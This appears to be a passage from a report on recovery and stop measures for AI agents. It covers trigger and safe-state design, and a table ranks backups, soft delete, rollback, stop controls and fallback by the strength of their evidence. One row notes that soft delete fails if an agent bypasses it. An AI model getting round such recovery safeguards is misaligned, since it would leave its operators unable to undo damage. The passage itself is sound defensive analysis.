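There is little direct evidence on how much the ability to undo actions makes people careless. Experienced Claude Code users manually approve fewer actions, which could be because they have checkpoints or because they know the tool better. Anthropic's data can't separate these explanations.

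### When nobody can define the trigger

Triggers and safe states are easier to define for an escalator than for an agent that might do almost anything. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes a related criticism of the EU's AI Act. It argues that the Act assumes a system has clear limits when a company deploys it and fairly stable risks afterwards, which is often untrue of agents.

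A company can't list every trigger, but it can still act on a few general signs, such as data disappearing without explanation, much as nuclear operators do with symptom-based procedures.

Safe states are harder to define, since some agents, such as one running a pump, can't safely pause. If nobody can say what the agent should do when interrupted, the company can have it work on a copy or draft actions for a person to carry out. If neither is possible, that is a good reason not to give the agent the job. A company that goes ahead anyway can't count a stop control as a safeguard.

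### Which measures have the best evidence

This ranking reflects how well the evidence supports each measure, and some neighbouring places could reasonably be swapped.

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restore drills and separate backups | A successful restore proves that the backup works | Proves it only for that day and that kind of loss |
| 2 | Soft delete | The data survives by design | Fails if the agent can bypass it or nobody notices in time |
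| 3 | Frequent checkpoints and partial rollback | Small experiments with repair agents | Mixed results, and most product checkpoints cover only files |
| 4 | Recovery steps shown where the damage appears | A randomised trial in simulated surgery | Reported use hardly rose in one real hospital |
| 5 | Advance authority to stop | Knight Capital and surveys of clinicians | People with permission often don't act |
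| 6 | Controls between delegation and shutdown | A review of 695 incidents | Shows that the controls are missing, not that they work |
| 7 | A stop control on every device | A few incidents | Too slow for deletions that take seconds |
| 8 | A constant display | Experiments with pilots | Pilots often missed what the display showed |
| 9 | Automatic fallback | Reasoning from other kinds of software | No published tests with agents |

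A company doesn't have to introduce the measures in this order. A stop control on the phone ranks seventh because only a few incidents support it, but a developer may be able to add one in days, and a false stop usually delays work by a few minutes. Partial rollback ranks higher but could take months to build for a large database. The company can test its backups while it builds both.
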